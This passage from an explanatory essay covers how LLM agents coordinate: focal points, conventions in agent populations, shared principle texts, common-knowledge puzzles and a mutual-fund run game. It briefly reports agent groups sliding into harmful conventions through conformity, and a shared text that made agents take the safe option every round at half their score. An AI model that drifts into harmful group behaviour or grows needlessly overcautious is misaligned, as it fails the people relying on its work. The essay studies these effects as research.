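| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models match or beat people in most rows, but they seem to coordinate differently. Trying to coordinate raised people's agreement by 65% to 82%, but raised the models' by only 8% to 13%. The models already agreed without being asked to, so most of their coordination probably comes from shared habits, with little reasoning about the partner.

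Shared habits work best within a family of models. The Llama and Qwen columns each combine models from one family, and Aharon and colleagues report that using a single family substantially improves coordination. They also found that in Nottingham, people clearly did better than a mix of seven Llama, Qwen and OpenAI models.

People and models often chose differently on individual questions. When asked to choose among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people in Nottingham mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people chose Florida when they were trying to match. Models tended to choose whichever option came first, although the order was shuffled from run to run. When the prompt recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, they nearly always chose Ontario, the only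 one in Canada. Any of these reasons would produce a match if both players used it.

Extra reasoning didn't help here either. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often wrote longer justifications and then chose the first option in the shuffled list. Coordination rose to the human level or above it when Aharon and colleagues told the models that they and their partners were from Nottingham. On a question about times of the week, nearly all the models then chose Saturday night, as people had. This cultural hint worked much like a small shared specification because it gave every model the same frame of reference.

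Focal points can also settle games in which the players' interests partly conflict. In the Bargaining Table game, two players each assign every disc on a board to themselves or the other player. If they agree on who gets a disc, that player receives its value, and otherwise both lose 20% of it. Each player would like more discs, but "give each disc to the nearest player" is a salient way to avoid disputes. GPT-oss-120B's results came closest to those of an agent that follows this rule.

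### Conventions that grow from repeated play

Agents that meet repeatedly don't need an obvious option at the start, because precedent can create one. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. Two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. The prompt doesn't mention the wider population.

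Every population settled on a single letter. Three of the four models tested did so within 15 rounds of play, and the result held for groups of up to 200 agents. Every letter paid the same, so payoff dominance and risk dominance can't explain which one the agents settled on.

Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, to see how this happens. An agent based on Llama-3.1-70B kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. If two agents following this rule only played each other, they could swap letters forever, like the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in the lever game. In a population, each agent's next partner is usually a different agent, so the swapping breaks up and a small lead for one letter can grow.

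The agents showed no preference between Q and M in the first round, but they developed one in response to their histories, so populations tended to settle on M. An agent that had tried M and met Q, then tried Q and met M, went back to M 85% of the time. After the reverse sequence, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed this preference.

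Some conventions formed this way were much easier to overturn than others. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. With Llama-3.1-70B, a population that had settled on the weaker letter abandoned it even when no such agents were added.

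Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may simply have recognized a well-known experiment from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that recognizing the game isn't enough for the agents to converge, because they still have to adapt to the letters they see during play. This seems right, since an agent can know that the players end up agreeing without knowing which letter they will agree on. The objection does limit how far the result generalizes, because agents with different training, or in an unfamiliar game, might interpret their histories in incompatible ways.

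Agents may also converge without any reward for it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary opinions. They then picked agents one at a time, showed them everybody else's opinion and asked them to choose again. Let *m* be the lead of the first opinion, which is its share of the group minus the other's share. For nearly every model tested, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

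$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

The number β, the "majority force", measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of a group holds the first opinion, so that *m* is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent chooses that opinion with probability 69%, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is 55%, so the majority tends to shrink. The threshold between growing and shrinking is β = 1.

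Complete agreement takes a stronger force. Even in a unanimous group, an agent dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of *N* agents therefore has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters, which falls below one when β is above half the natural logarithm of *N*. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as groups get larger. Together, these effects limit how large a group of each model can be and still reach complete agreement. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000.

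*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception, arguing that agents follow a large majority in groups of any size but have more trouble recognizing a narrow one in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues had found that longer lists made little difference when they asked the models to count. These findings could both be true if the models can count opinions accurately when asked but don't count them when choosing one.

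These agents were copying each other, and nothing in the experiment gave them a reason to agree. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, show "a basic ingredient is in place" but don't show that agents can already cooperate on complex tasks. Majority-following can also preserve a bad convention. De Marzo described later work in which groups of individually well-behaved agents settled into harmful behavior through conformity, and undoing the original cause did not simply reverse it. In the stag hunt, a population that follows the majority would stay at hare if it started there.

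### Why the results differ

Populations of LLM agents reach conventions easily, but pairs often fail at a game with a light bulb. The table compares the conditions. In Hayler and colleagues' "repeated signalling" game, agents played ten rounds of a game like Cat & Dog, with colored levers in place of the animals and shapes in place of the light. The maximum score is 100, and the safe option earns 50.

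| Experiment | Partners | History of play? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | Different models | No | Below the safe score |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equally good codes | Programs by different models | No | 9.5 out of 10 |
| Repeated signalling | Same model, choosing as it plays | Yes | 83 to 96 out of 100 |
| Repeated signalling | Programs by different models | Yes | 25 out of 100 |
| Naming game (Ashery and colleagues) | Same model | Yes | Full agreement |
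| Majority-following (De Marzo and colleagues) | Same model | Current opinions only | Full agreement up to a size limit |

A history of earlier rounds helps copies of one model coordinate. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in a single round of Cat & Dog, even when each played with itself, but did well when they played ten rounds. Different models can coordinate without a history if the labels suggest one obvious code.

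The programs in the fourth row scored low even though they could also see what had happened in earlier rounds, because they disagreed about how to use that history. Grok 4.1 Fast's program matched shapes with colors in the order the prompt listed them, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro's used alphabetical order, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2's program revealed the correct lever in the first round, then used a square for "same as last time" and a circle for "changed". A method of learning from history is a convention, and independently written programs may not share it.

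The population experiments avoid this difficulty because every agent runs on the same model and probably reads its history similarly. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) also concludes from the literature that LLM populations reach shared conventions, and that the outcomes depend on the model's architecture. Ashery and colleagues left mixed populations to future work. Until somebody tests them, the success of single-model populations is weak evidence about agents from competing developers.

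### A shared text of principles

If models don't share conventions, developers could give them a common text. Hayler and colleagues call such a text a "coordination-friendly definition" and added one to the agents' prompts. It doesn't mention any particular game, and it tells agents to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. An agent checks whether an equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use, and whether the players could just as well swap roles.

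In Cat & Dog, it worked completely for agents that chose their actions during play. Every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5, because Alice always removed the wall. Giving the models examples of good coordination from three other games was much less reliable. The text reduced the rate of serious coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Each model played with itself in these tests, so they don't show how well the text works between different models.

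The price was excess caution. In the repeated signalling game, Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged 96 and GPT-5.2 had averaged 83. With the text, both scored exactly 50, because they took the safe option in all ten rounds and never built up a convention. The text removed failures that had occurred in 4% of Grok's games, at the cost of nearly half its score. In another game, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. Grok's failure rate there rose from 14% to 30%, as each player waited for the other to go first. (Its average score still improved, because a deadlock costs far less than a collapse.)

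Programs gained less from the text. Programs written by different models improved from −0.5 to 4.5 in Cat & Dog, but the text hardly helped in most other games. Hayler and colleagues also had a language model write and revise such texts automatically, keeping those that made independently written programs score better together. The winning version is one sentence instructing agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. It did better than the handwritten text for Grok 4.1 Fast and brought modest gains when different models were paired.

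### Sharing a rule and knowing that others follow it

Hayler and colleagues compare their text to the "constitutions" that developers write to give models common safety standards. Technical protocols can also provide shared rules. De Marzo and colleagues mention Agent2Agent, which Google released to make agents built with different frameworks easier to connect. A published document of either kind can select an equilibrium, but only if it contains a rule that settles the choice.

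General good behavior may not be enough to select an outcome. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two Waymo self-driving cars at a narrow passage, each hesitating to let the other through. Yielding works well with assertive human drivers, but two cars that share this policy get stuck. They needed a rule that gives them different roles, such as "the car going left goes first". Models don't reliably choose the same rule. In a simulated tunnel, Claude Opus 4.5 decided that the player going right should wait and called this a natural convention, while GPT-5.2 decided that the player going right should go first.

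Even a precise rule may not be enough if agents don't know who else follows it. Suppose a specification says that "light on" means cat. If developers build both agents to apply this rule whatever they believe about each other, the agents earn 10 every time, because the developers have done the coordinating. But an agent built this way loses 10 whenever it meets one that uses the opposite code.

An agent that decides for itself whether to apply the rule must also be confident enough that its partner applies it. Alice should signal only if she is more than 3/4 sure that Bob will read the light according to the specification. Bob should guess only if he is at least 52.5% sure that Alice used it, because otherwise he does better by giving up for 0.5. The regress from the stag hunt then returns. Publishing the specification isn't evidence that a particular agent follows it, so publication doesn't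 end the regress unless each agent can tell that its partner follows the specification.

The rule "avoid arbitrary conventions" avoids most of this difficulty. If Alice removes the wall, Bob only has to name the animal he can see, whatever text he has read. If Bob follows the rule and Alice doesn't, he gives up when he sees a light, which earns him little but carries no risk. The prompt for programs did include the information that their partners came from "similar instructions", but removing the wall would have been sensible without it. The success of the text in Cat & Dog is therefore evidence for shared rules, but only weak evidence about common knowledge of them.

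Coordination is harder in the stag hunt. A specification to hunt stag is worth following with an unknown partner only if at least three quarters of potential partners also follow it, assuming the rest hunt hare. A developer whose agents make up half the population could not reach that threshold alone. An agent that knows nothing about its partner can easily follow a specification to prefer actions that make sense however the partner behaves, but in the stag hunt that means hunting hare.

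## How close to common knowledge software agents can come, and how close they need to be

An agent that doubts whether its partner follows the same specification could ask, but a partner that answers "yes" doesn't know whether the answer arrived, and may hold back for that reason. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s because it also affects processors that exchange messages over a network.

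### The coordinated attack problem

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) discusses a puzzle about two generals camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but either would lose by attacking alone, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

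Suppose every messenger gets through tonight. General A proposes to attack at dawn. B receives the proposal, but A doesn't know this and so won't attack yet. B sends a confirmation, which arrives, but B doesn't know that it did. A confirms the confirmation, but the same uncertainty follows every further message, so the generals never attack.

The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered. If no message arrives, B hasn't heard of the plan, so zero messages are not enough. Suppose that *k* messages are not enough but *k* + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the other one must attack even if the last message gets lost. But then *k* messages are enough, which contradicts the assumption.

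Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if any message might fail to arrive, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. When something is common knowledge in a group, each member knows that it is. Suppose Ben receives the last message. Ann's records would look the same if it had been lost, so the same things are common knowledge whether or not it arrives. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and so on back to the first.

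Reliable delivery isn't enough for common knowledge either if the timing is uncertain. Suppose every message from Ann to Ben arrives, either instantly or after exactly 10 milliseconds, and doesn't mention when she sent it. Ann has to wait 10 milliseconds before she knows that Ben has it. Each further level of "Ann knows that Ben knows" takes another 10 milliseconds. After a second they have a hundred levels, but they never have all of them. If the two share a perfect clock and Ann writes the sending time in the message, then after 10 milliseconds it is common knowledge that she sent it.

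Real clocks and networks always vary a little, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no practical system can gain common knowledge of anything new. Fagin and colleagues point out that in a system with finite memory, common knowledge amounts to some large finite number of levels. The agents still can't reach it, so the infinite length of the chain is not the obstacle.

### The electronic mail game

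Each general will attack only if certain that the other will too. Most agents would accept a small risk, and the stag hunt requires only 75% confidence that the other player will hunt stag. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that coordination can fail even when agents accept some risk.

In Rubinstein's game, only one of the two players learns which of two coordination games they are playing. In a version with the payoffs of the running example, there is a 10% chance that the forest has no stag, in which case hunting stag yields 0. Only Ann knows whether there is a stag. If there is one, her computer automatically sends a message to Ben's. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Each hunter then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses what to hunt.

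| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| No stag, so no messages | 10% |
| Ann's first message gets lost | 0.9% |
| Ben's confirmation gets lost | 0.891% |
| Ann's second message gets lost | 0.882% |
| … | … |

If Ben has received nothing, either there is no stag or Ann's message got lost. The odds are 10 to 0.9 that there is no stag, so Ben is 92% sure of it and hunts hare.

Next, suppose Ann sees that there is a stag but gets no confirmation. Either her message got lost (0.9%) or it arrived and Ben's confirmation got lost (0.891%). In general, the probability that her own message got lost is

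$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2-\varepsilon},$$

where ε is the chance of losing any one message. Here it is 50.25%. If Ben didn't get the message, he hunts hare, so Ann can be at most 49.75% sure that he will hunt stag. She needs 75%, so she hunts hare.

Now suppose Ben has received one message but no reply to his confirmation. By the same calculation, he thinks it more likely than not that his confirmation got lost. If it did, Ann will hunt hare, so he does too. The same argument applies after any number of messages. On average, 99 messages arrive before one gets lost, but the hunters still hunt hare every time.

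A more reliable network doesn't help. If only one message in a million gets lost, an agent that gets no reply still puts the chance that its own message was lost at just over one half. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, show that the unravelling happens however small the initial doubt about the stag is, provided that the chance of losing a message is smaller still. *Faulty Communication* reports that Rubinstein's conclusion also holds with more realistic timing of messages and in groups of more than two players who don't all meet at once.

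### When fewer messages work better

The confirmations cause the trouble. Suppose instead that Ann's computer sends one message and Ben's is not set up to reply. Ann then expects no reply, so she remains 99% sure that Ben knows about the stag. There is now an equilibrium in which she hunts whenever there is a stag and he hunts whenever he gets the message, and they succeed 99% of the times there is a stag.

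Suppose instead that both hunters know the computers will stop after a fixed number of messages. The hunter who sends the last one doesn't expect a reply and is 99% sure that it arrived. But a hunter who expects a reply and doesn't get one reasons as before, so the two go for the stag together only if every message arrives. This happens 98% of the time with a limit of two messages, but only 61% of the time with a limit of fifty.

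A third party can also help. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge" (2003)* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. For example, suppose a mediator who sees the stag sends each hunter a separate message, each with a 1% chance of getting lost. A hunter who receives one is 99% sure that the other has too, so both can hunt stag even though neither knows that the other knows about the stag.

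### Common p-belief

The number of levels of knowledge is a poor measure of how close agents are to common knowledge. The hunters don't coordinate even after ninety-nine confirmations, which give them many levels, but they coordinate almost perfectly after the mediator's two messages, which give them hardly any.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced a better approximation of common knowledge. An event is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, sets out a shorter way to check for it. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that it has happened. Every *p*-evident event is common *p*-belief whenever it happens.

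Common 3/4-belief is enough to sustain stag in the running example. Let the event be that both hunters have read a notice announcing a stag, and suppose that anyone who has read it is at least 3/4 sure that the other hunter has too. Let each hunter go for the stag after reading the notice. A hunter who has read it then has the confidence that stag requires, so neither gains by switching. (A hunter who hasn't read the notice can do whatever pays best. If that is hunting stag, it only makes stag more attractive to the other.)

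If the notice might be wrong, a hunter who is 3/4 sure that there is a stag and 3/4 sure that the other hunter will join in may be only 1/2 sure of both, because the doubts add up. By Morris's bound, common *p*-belief guarantees a joint probability of at least 2*p* − 1 in such cases. Common 7/8-belief that there is a stag therefore guarantees at least 3/4, which is always enough.

In the mail game, the hunters never have even common 1/2-belief that there is a stag. Any event that can happen only if there is a stag includes a case in which the computers send the fewest messages. In that case, one of the hunters can't tell whether the computers sent that many messages or one fewer. The case with one fewer is more likely and lies outside the event, so that hunter is less than 50% sure that the event has happened, and the event is not 1/2-evident.

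The mail game would be harmless if a hare were worth 1.9 instead of 3. A hunter would then need to be only 47.5% sure that the other will hunt the stag, and Ann is 49.75% sure that her message arrived even when she gets no reply. She could therefore hunt whenever there is a stag, and Ben could hunt whenever he gets a message. When a hare is worth 3, stag is vulnerable because it is not risk-dominant, as in global games.

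An agent can also be fairly confident at every level without having common *p*-belief. In a small example from Morris, Ben thinks it 2/3 likely that a certain fact is true and 2/3 likely that Ann believes that he believes it, but only 1/3 likely that both are true, because they hold in different sets of states of the world. He also gives every longer chain of this kind a probability of 2/3. Morris shows that every separate chain can even hold at a high probability while common *p*-belief fails for every *p* above 1/2. Asking an AI agent separately how sure it is of each level would therefore not show whether it has the kind of belief that coordination requires.

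Morris and Shin find that for self-interested players in a game with finitely many actions, common *p*-belief with *p* close to 1 is necessary and sufficient for coordinating nearly as well as common knowledge would allow. Common *p*-belief is less useful when the options form a continuum. Suppose players want to choose the same number as each other, and the best number for the group depends on circumstances. If the circumstances are common knowledge, there is an equilibrium in which the players always choose the best number. Morris and Shin describe a case in which, with common *p*-belief, however close *p* is to 1, the players choose one fixed number regardless of the circumstances in every equilibrium.

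Even in the stag hunt, common *p*-belief only preserves the stag equilibrium. It doesn't solve the selection problem, because it is also an equilibrium for both hunters to ignore the notice and hunt hare.

### Weaker forms that software can reach

Common *p*-belief deals with messages that might not arrive. Halpern and Moses define other approximations for messages that arrive at uncertain times. They start by writing common knowledge of a fact φ as the weakest condition *X* that satisfies

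$$X \equiv E(\varphi \wedge X),$$

where *E* means "everyone knows". That is, everyone knows both that φ is true and that *X* holds. Changing *E* gives the weaker forms.

| Form | What replaces "everyone knows" | What software could use | What agents can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a time bound | Everyone comes to know within the same interval of length ε | Broadcasts that reach everyone within ε of each other | Act within ε of each other |
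| Eventual | Everyone knows at some time | A message queue that always delivers, however late | Both act sooner or later |
| Timestamped | Everyone knows at time *T* on their own clock | Roughly synchronized clocks, or numbered rounds | Act at the same clock reading or in the same round |

Suppose that two agents' clocks differ by at most 5 milliseconds and that messages take at most 200 milliseconds to arrive. Ann's agent sends a message at noon by its own clock and includes the time. Both agents can count on the message having arrived by the time either clock shows 205 milliseconds past noon. If each acts when its own clock shows that time, they act within 5 milliseconds of each other, which is close enough for them to switch to a new data format between orders.

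These forms don't help if a message might never arrive. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will too. If every message arrives but there is no limit on the delay, agents can use messages to reach eventual common knowledge but not the time-bound form. Software often resends a message until it gets through, which turns the risk of loss into a risk of delay.

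Some tasks need different time limits for different agents. Gonczarowski and Moses (2013), in *Timely Common Knowledge*, describe a car wash with one robot that washes the left side in 4 minutes, another that washes the right side in 6, and a third that dries the car. Drying has to start after both sides are clean but within 5 minutes of the first side being finished, or the car gets water stains. The left robot can therefore start at most 3 minutes before the right one and at most 7 minutes after it. Gonczarowski and Moses define a form of common knowledge in which each robot has its own condition for starting. They prove that such tasks require this form of common knowledge, and that the robots finish as early as possible if each starts as soon as its condition holds.

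Shared memory comes closer to common knowledge. Halpern and Moses note that when processors share a memory and base their knowledge on its contents, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. This is only partly true of LLM agents that use a shared log, because they usually copy parts of it into their own contexts at different times. If every agent reads the log up to entry 40 before it starts round 5, then the first 40 entries are timestamped common knowledge, with round 5 as the timestamp.

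A common prompt avoids the problem with messages because the agents don't have to exchange any. The impossibility theorem concerns gaining common knowledge, so it allows for facts that were common knowledge from the start. Halpern and Moses give the example of information that designers put into every processor before it joins the system. A prompt works in the same way if every agent that could take part has it. If agents without it might also take part, it can still produce common *p*-belief. Suppose any agent that has the prompt is 90% confident that its partner has it too. Whenever two such agents meet, it is common 0.9-belief that both have the prompt, which is more than the stag hunt requires. The agents do need good grounds for that 90% confidence.

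### Whether agents need common knowledge

Fagin and colleagues see a paradox here. Agreement and coordination seem to require common knowledge, which nobody can reach, yet people and computers coordinate all the time. They resolve it in two ways. First, most tasks don't require the exact simultaneity that the generals want, so the weaker forms of common knowledge are enough. Second, a model with coarser units of time may be good enough. If two agents act in rounds and every message arrives in the right round, it doesn't matter that one agent reads the message a few milliseconds before the other. The designer can treat the message as common knowledge, provided the task doesn't depend on what happens within a round.

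Halpern and Moses describe a distributed database whose sites record the same transaction at slightly different times. Until every site has recorded it, their records disagree, and sites that act in the meantime may act inconsistently.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman goes further in *Uncommon Knowledge*, arguing that people probably never have even approximate common knowledge, including when they look at an object together. His reasoning relies on small differences in how two people perceive the same thing. This seems less worrying for software agents, which can receive exactly the same text. But they may still interpret it differently, as happened when the models disagreed about which player in a tunnel should wait.

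For agents that accept some risk, the mail game is the strongest evidence that something close to common knowledge is necessary. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, replies that coordinating in such a situation would be rational, so a model that predicts otherwise must contain a false assumption. He mainly doubts the assumption that the players have common knowledge of their own rationality, which the induction relies on because each step requires one player to believe that the other has followed the previous step.

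Doubt about this can restore coordination, but only if it is large enough. Suppose Ann is 80% sure that Ben doesn't think the problem through and hunts stag as soon as he has received one message. Once she gets a confirmation, she expects at least 3.2 from stag, so she hunts it. Suppose Ben is 80% sure that Ann hunts stag as soon as she gets one confirmation. His second message shows that she has one, so he hunts stag too. They now both hunt stag whenever at least three messages arrive, which happens 97% of the time when there is a stag. Both are rational, but Ben doesn't hunt stag as early as Ann expects.

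This argument is more convincing for ordinary people than for advanced AI agents. Copies of a model that can follow the whole induction, and that know this about each other, cannot rely on such doubts. They would do better to agree in advance to ignore all confirmations after the first, but a self-interested agent has a reason to break that agreement. If Ann gets no confirmation, hunting stag gives her an expected payoff of 1.99, while hunting hare gives her 3.

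The agents' goals therefore matter as much as their knowledge. Morris and Shin distinguish self-interested players from agents that reliably follow the rules they are given, as processors usually do. With such agents, the designer can tell Ann to hunt whenever there is a stag and Ben to hunt whenever he gets a message. They succeed 99% of the time when there is a stag, no matter how many confirmations follow, and they don't need common *p*-belief.

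Agents that choose for themselves but care about their combined payoff can do equally well. A joint stag hunt is worth 8 to the pair, two hares are worth 6, and one hare with a failed stag hunt is worth 3. If Ben hunts stag with probability *p*, the pair expects 3 + 5*p* when Ann hunts stag and 6 − 3*p* when she hunts hare. She should hunt stag if *p* is at least 37.5%, and even without a confirmation she is 49.75% sure that her message arrived. Two agents that work for the same owner could coordinate this way. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent, each looking after its own side, would still need to be at least 75% sure that the other will cooperate.

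## What AI agents do with and without common knowledge of the payoffs

The rival theories predict different behavior depending on whether agents know the payoffs exactly or only receive private signals about them, so experimenters can compare the two cases. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct comparison so far in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper. They gave the same coordination game to LLM agents and to Q-learning agents, which learn the value of each action by trial and error.

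### A run on a mutual fund

Fifty investors each hold one share in a mutual fund. Thirty are active and choose whether to redeem their share now or stay. The other twenty always stay. Redeeming pays 1. To raise the cash, the fund has to sell assets at a discount, which uses up 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out. If *W* investors redeem, each of those who stay gets

$$2\theta \cdot \frac{50 - 1.25\,W}{50 - W},$$

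where θ is the fundamental, between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.55. Staying then pays 1.10 if nobody redeems, but only 0.72 if all 29 other active investors do. An investor does better by staying if at most 13 of the others redeem, and by redeeming if 14 or more do.

Whatever the others do, redeeming is better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is better when θ is above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77). Between these bounds, "all redeem" and "all stay" are both equilibria if θ is common knowledge, and every active investor prefers "all stay".

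In the other version, each investor sees θ plus a private error drawn uniformly from −η to η. Global games theory then predicts a single threshold, which is 0.572 under the Laplacian belief that every number of redemptions among the other 29 investors is equally likely. The fifty-fifty test of risk dominance instead assumes that each of the others redeems independently with probability 1/2, which makes staying worthwhile when θ is above 0.558. Anand and colleagues tested values of θ that were 0.025 apart, and both thresholds fall between 0.55 and 0.575, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

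| | Q-learning agents | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| θ known | All switch together near 0.558 | Split between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| θ known, fund may default | Redeem far too often | Almost the same split |
| Precise private signals (η = 0.01) | Close to the predicted threshold | Close to the predicted threshold |
| Vaguer private signals (η = 0.05) | Redeem more often than predicted | Close to the predicted share |

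### Q-learning agents that know the fundamental

Each Q-learning agent keeps estimates of what redeeming and staying are worth at each level of θ. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes chooses at random to explore. It then moves its estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. Exploration fades over 500,000 rounds. Nobody describes the game to the agents, and they don't model each other.

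After training, all thirty agents redeemed when θ was below a critical value and stayed when it was above. The critical value was the same across runs and matched the one predicted by the fifty-fifty test. Exploration probably explains this. At the start, every agent acts at random, so each learns which action has the higher payoff against opponents who are equally likely to do either. As the agents explore less, they begin to take that action consistently, which gives the others more reason to take it too.

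Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, found the same pattern with two Q-learning speculators. Each can attack a currency at a cost of 18. If both attack, each earns θ − 18, and a speculator who attacks alone loses 18 unless θ is at least 100. Both attacking and both holding back are equilibria when θ is between 18 and 100. By the fifty-fifty test, the speculators should switch to attacking at θ = 36. Yang kept θ fixed during each training session so the agents could learn what an attack was worth. In 1,000 sessions for each value of θ, the agents rarely ended up attacking when θ was below 36 and nearly always did when it was well above 36.

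These results count against the claim that a unique prediction requires a lack of common knowledge of the payoffs. No agent in either experiment had private information about θ, but one equilibrium emerged reliably. The results fit the learning theories better, including the prediction that learners in a large group end up at the risk-dominant outcome. Random exploration again adds noise to the agents' actions, and "common knowledge" may mean little for agents that have no beliefs about each other, but neither point implies that a unique prediction requires uncertainty about the payoffs.

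The selected outcome depends on how the agents learn. When Yang made them adjust their estimates ten times faster, the switch moved from 36 to about 40. When exploration faded very quickly, the agents hardly ever attacked. They soon learned that holding back gives a payoff of exactly 0, and stopped trying anything else.

Anand and colleagues found a larger distortion when they let the fund default. In this version, the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so average payoffs don't change and risk-neutral investors should behave as before. The Q-learning agents instead kept redeeming until θ reached roughly 0.85, well inside the range where staying is better whatever the others do. Suppose everyone stays at θ = 0.85, so that staying is worth 1.7 on average. Each default cuts an agent's estimate by a tenth, so six defaults in a row take it from 1.7 to 0.9, which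 is less than the sure payoff of 1. The agent then redeems and rarely tries staying again, so it seldom learns that it was just unlucky. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. When they reduced the losses in a default without changing the average return, the agents redeemed less. So a theory of what Q-learning agents will do has to include the spread of the payoffs, which isn't part of the fifty-fifty test.

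### LLM agents that know the fundamental

Anand and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open reasoning model from 2025, for the LLM investors and set its randomness to the minimum. Each investor was a separate call to the model with the same prompt, which gave the payoff formula and the value of θ.

The investors all redeemed at low values of θ and all stayed at high ones. At values in between, some redeemed and others stayed. A split like this is not one of the two equilibria, and one group would always have done better by making the other choice. At θ = 0.55, if 14 or more investors redeem, those who stayed would have done better by redeeming. If 13 or fewer redeem, the redeemers would have done better by staying.

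The investors agreed about the payoffs but disagreed about what the others would do. In the version with default risk, Anand and colleagues extracted from each investor's reasoning the number of redemptions at which staying stops being worthwhile. At θ = 0.55 the average was 13.6, and the correct figure is 13.3. At the other values of θ the investors were almost exactly right. Some investors stayed because they expected everyone to go for the outcome that is best for all, and they became more common as θ rose. The rest redeemed because they expected the others to play safe, thought the others were equally likely to stay or redeem, or looked only at the worst case.

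*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar split in a game that ends as soon as any agent attacks. Some agents attacked in the first period because waiting risked the worst outcome, and one described attacking as the risk-dominant choice. Others held back because the game had no known end.

In effect, some investors followed payoff dominance and others followed risk or worst-case reasoning, which is also how game theorists are divided. This supports the critics of Harsanyi and Selten, who doubt that players can tell from rationality alone which criterion comes first. As in the light-bulb game, copies of one model didn't automatically share a convention. The global games view is right that knowing θ leaves the outcome open here, but its model predicts that when θ is known, either everyone redeems or nobody does. Only some investors redeemed.

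The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When Anand and colleagues removed the fund from the prompt and called the options Action A and Action B, fewer investors chose the action equivalent to redeeming, and more expected the others to coordinate on the better outcome. They suspect that training on human feedback has made the model cautious about money. A prompt that described the fund in ordinary language, without equations, gave roughly the same results as the original. Theories based only on payoffs can't explain the difference between the original prompt and the one with Actions A and B, but theories of focal points can, because they allow the description of a game to change what stands out.

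### LLM agents with private signals

In the private-signal version, Anand and colleagues told each LLM investor that θ could be anything from 0 to 1, explained how signal errors arise, and gave it a private signal. The investors no longer disagreed about how the others would behave. With θ = 0.55 and η = 0.05, all thirty expected the others to redeem if their signals were below some cutoff, and each worked out its own decision on that basis. When signals were precise, redemptions dropped sharply near the threshold that global games theory predicts.

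The investors were now using the same kind of rule, but they didn't always take the same action. In the round that Anand and colleagues analyzed in detail, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, because their signals fell on different sides of the cutoff. The theory predicts that on average 72% of the investors, or about 22, will redeem at that θ. A gap of six isn't much in a single round, but it suggests the investors' cutoff may have been slightly below 0.572.

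This result, though limited, is what Carlsson, van Damme, Morris and Shin would expect. It does not fit easily with the view that shared conventions select the equilibrium, since nobody gave the investors a convention about which outcome to choose. The outcome was also inefficient in the way the theory predicts, because most investors redeem when θ is between 0.5 and the cutoff, even though all of them would be better off staying.

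### Did the signals or the wording do the work?

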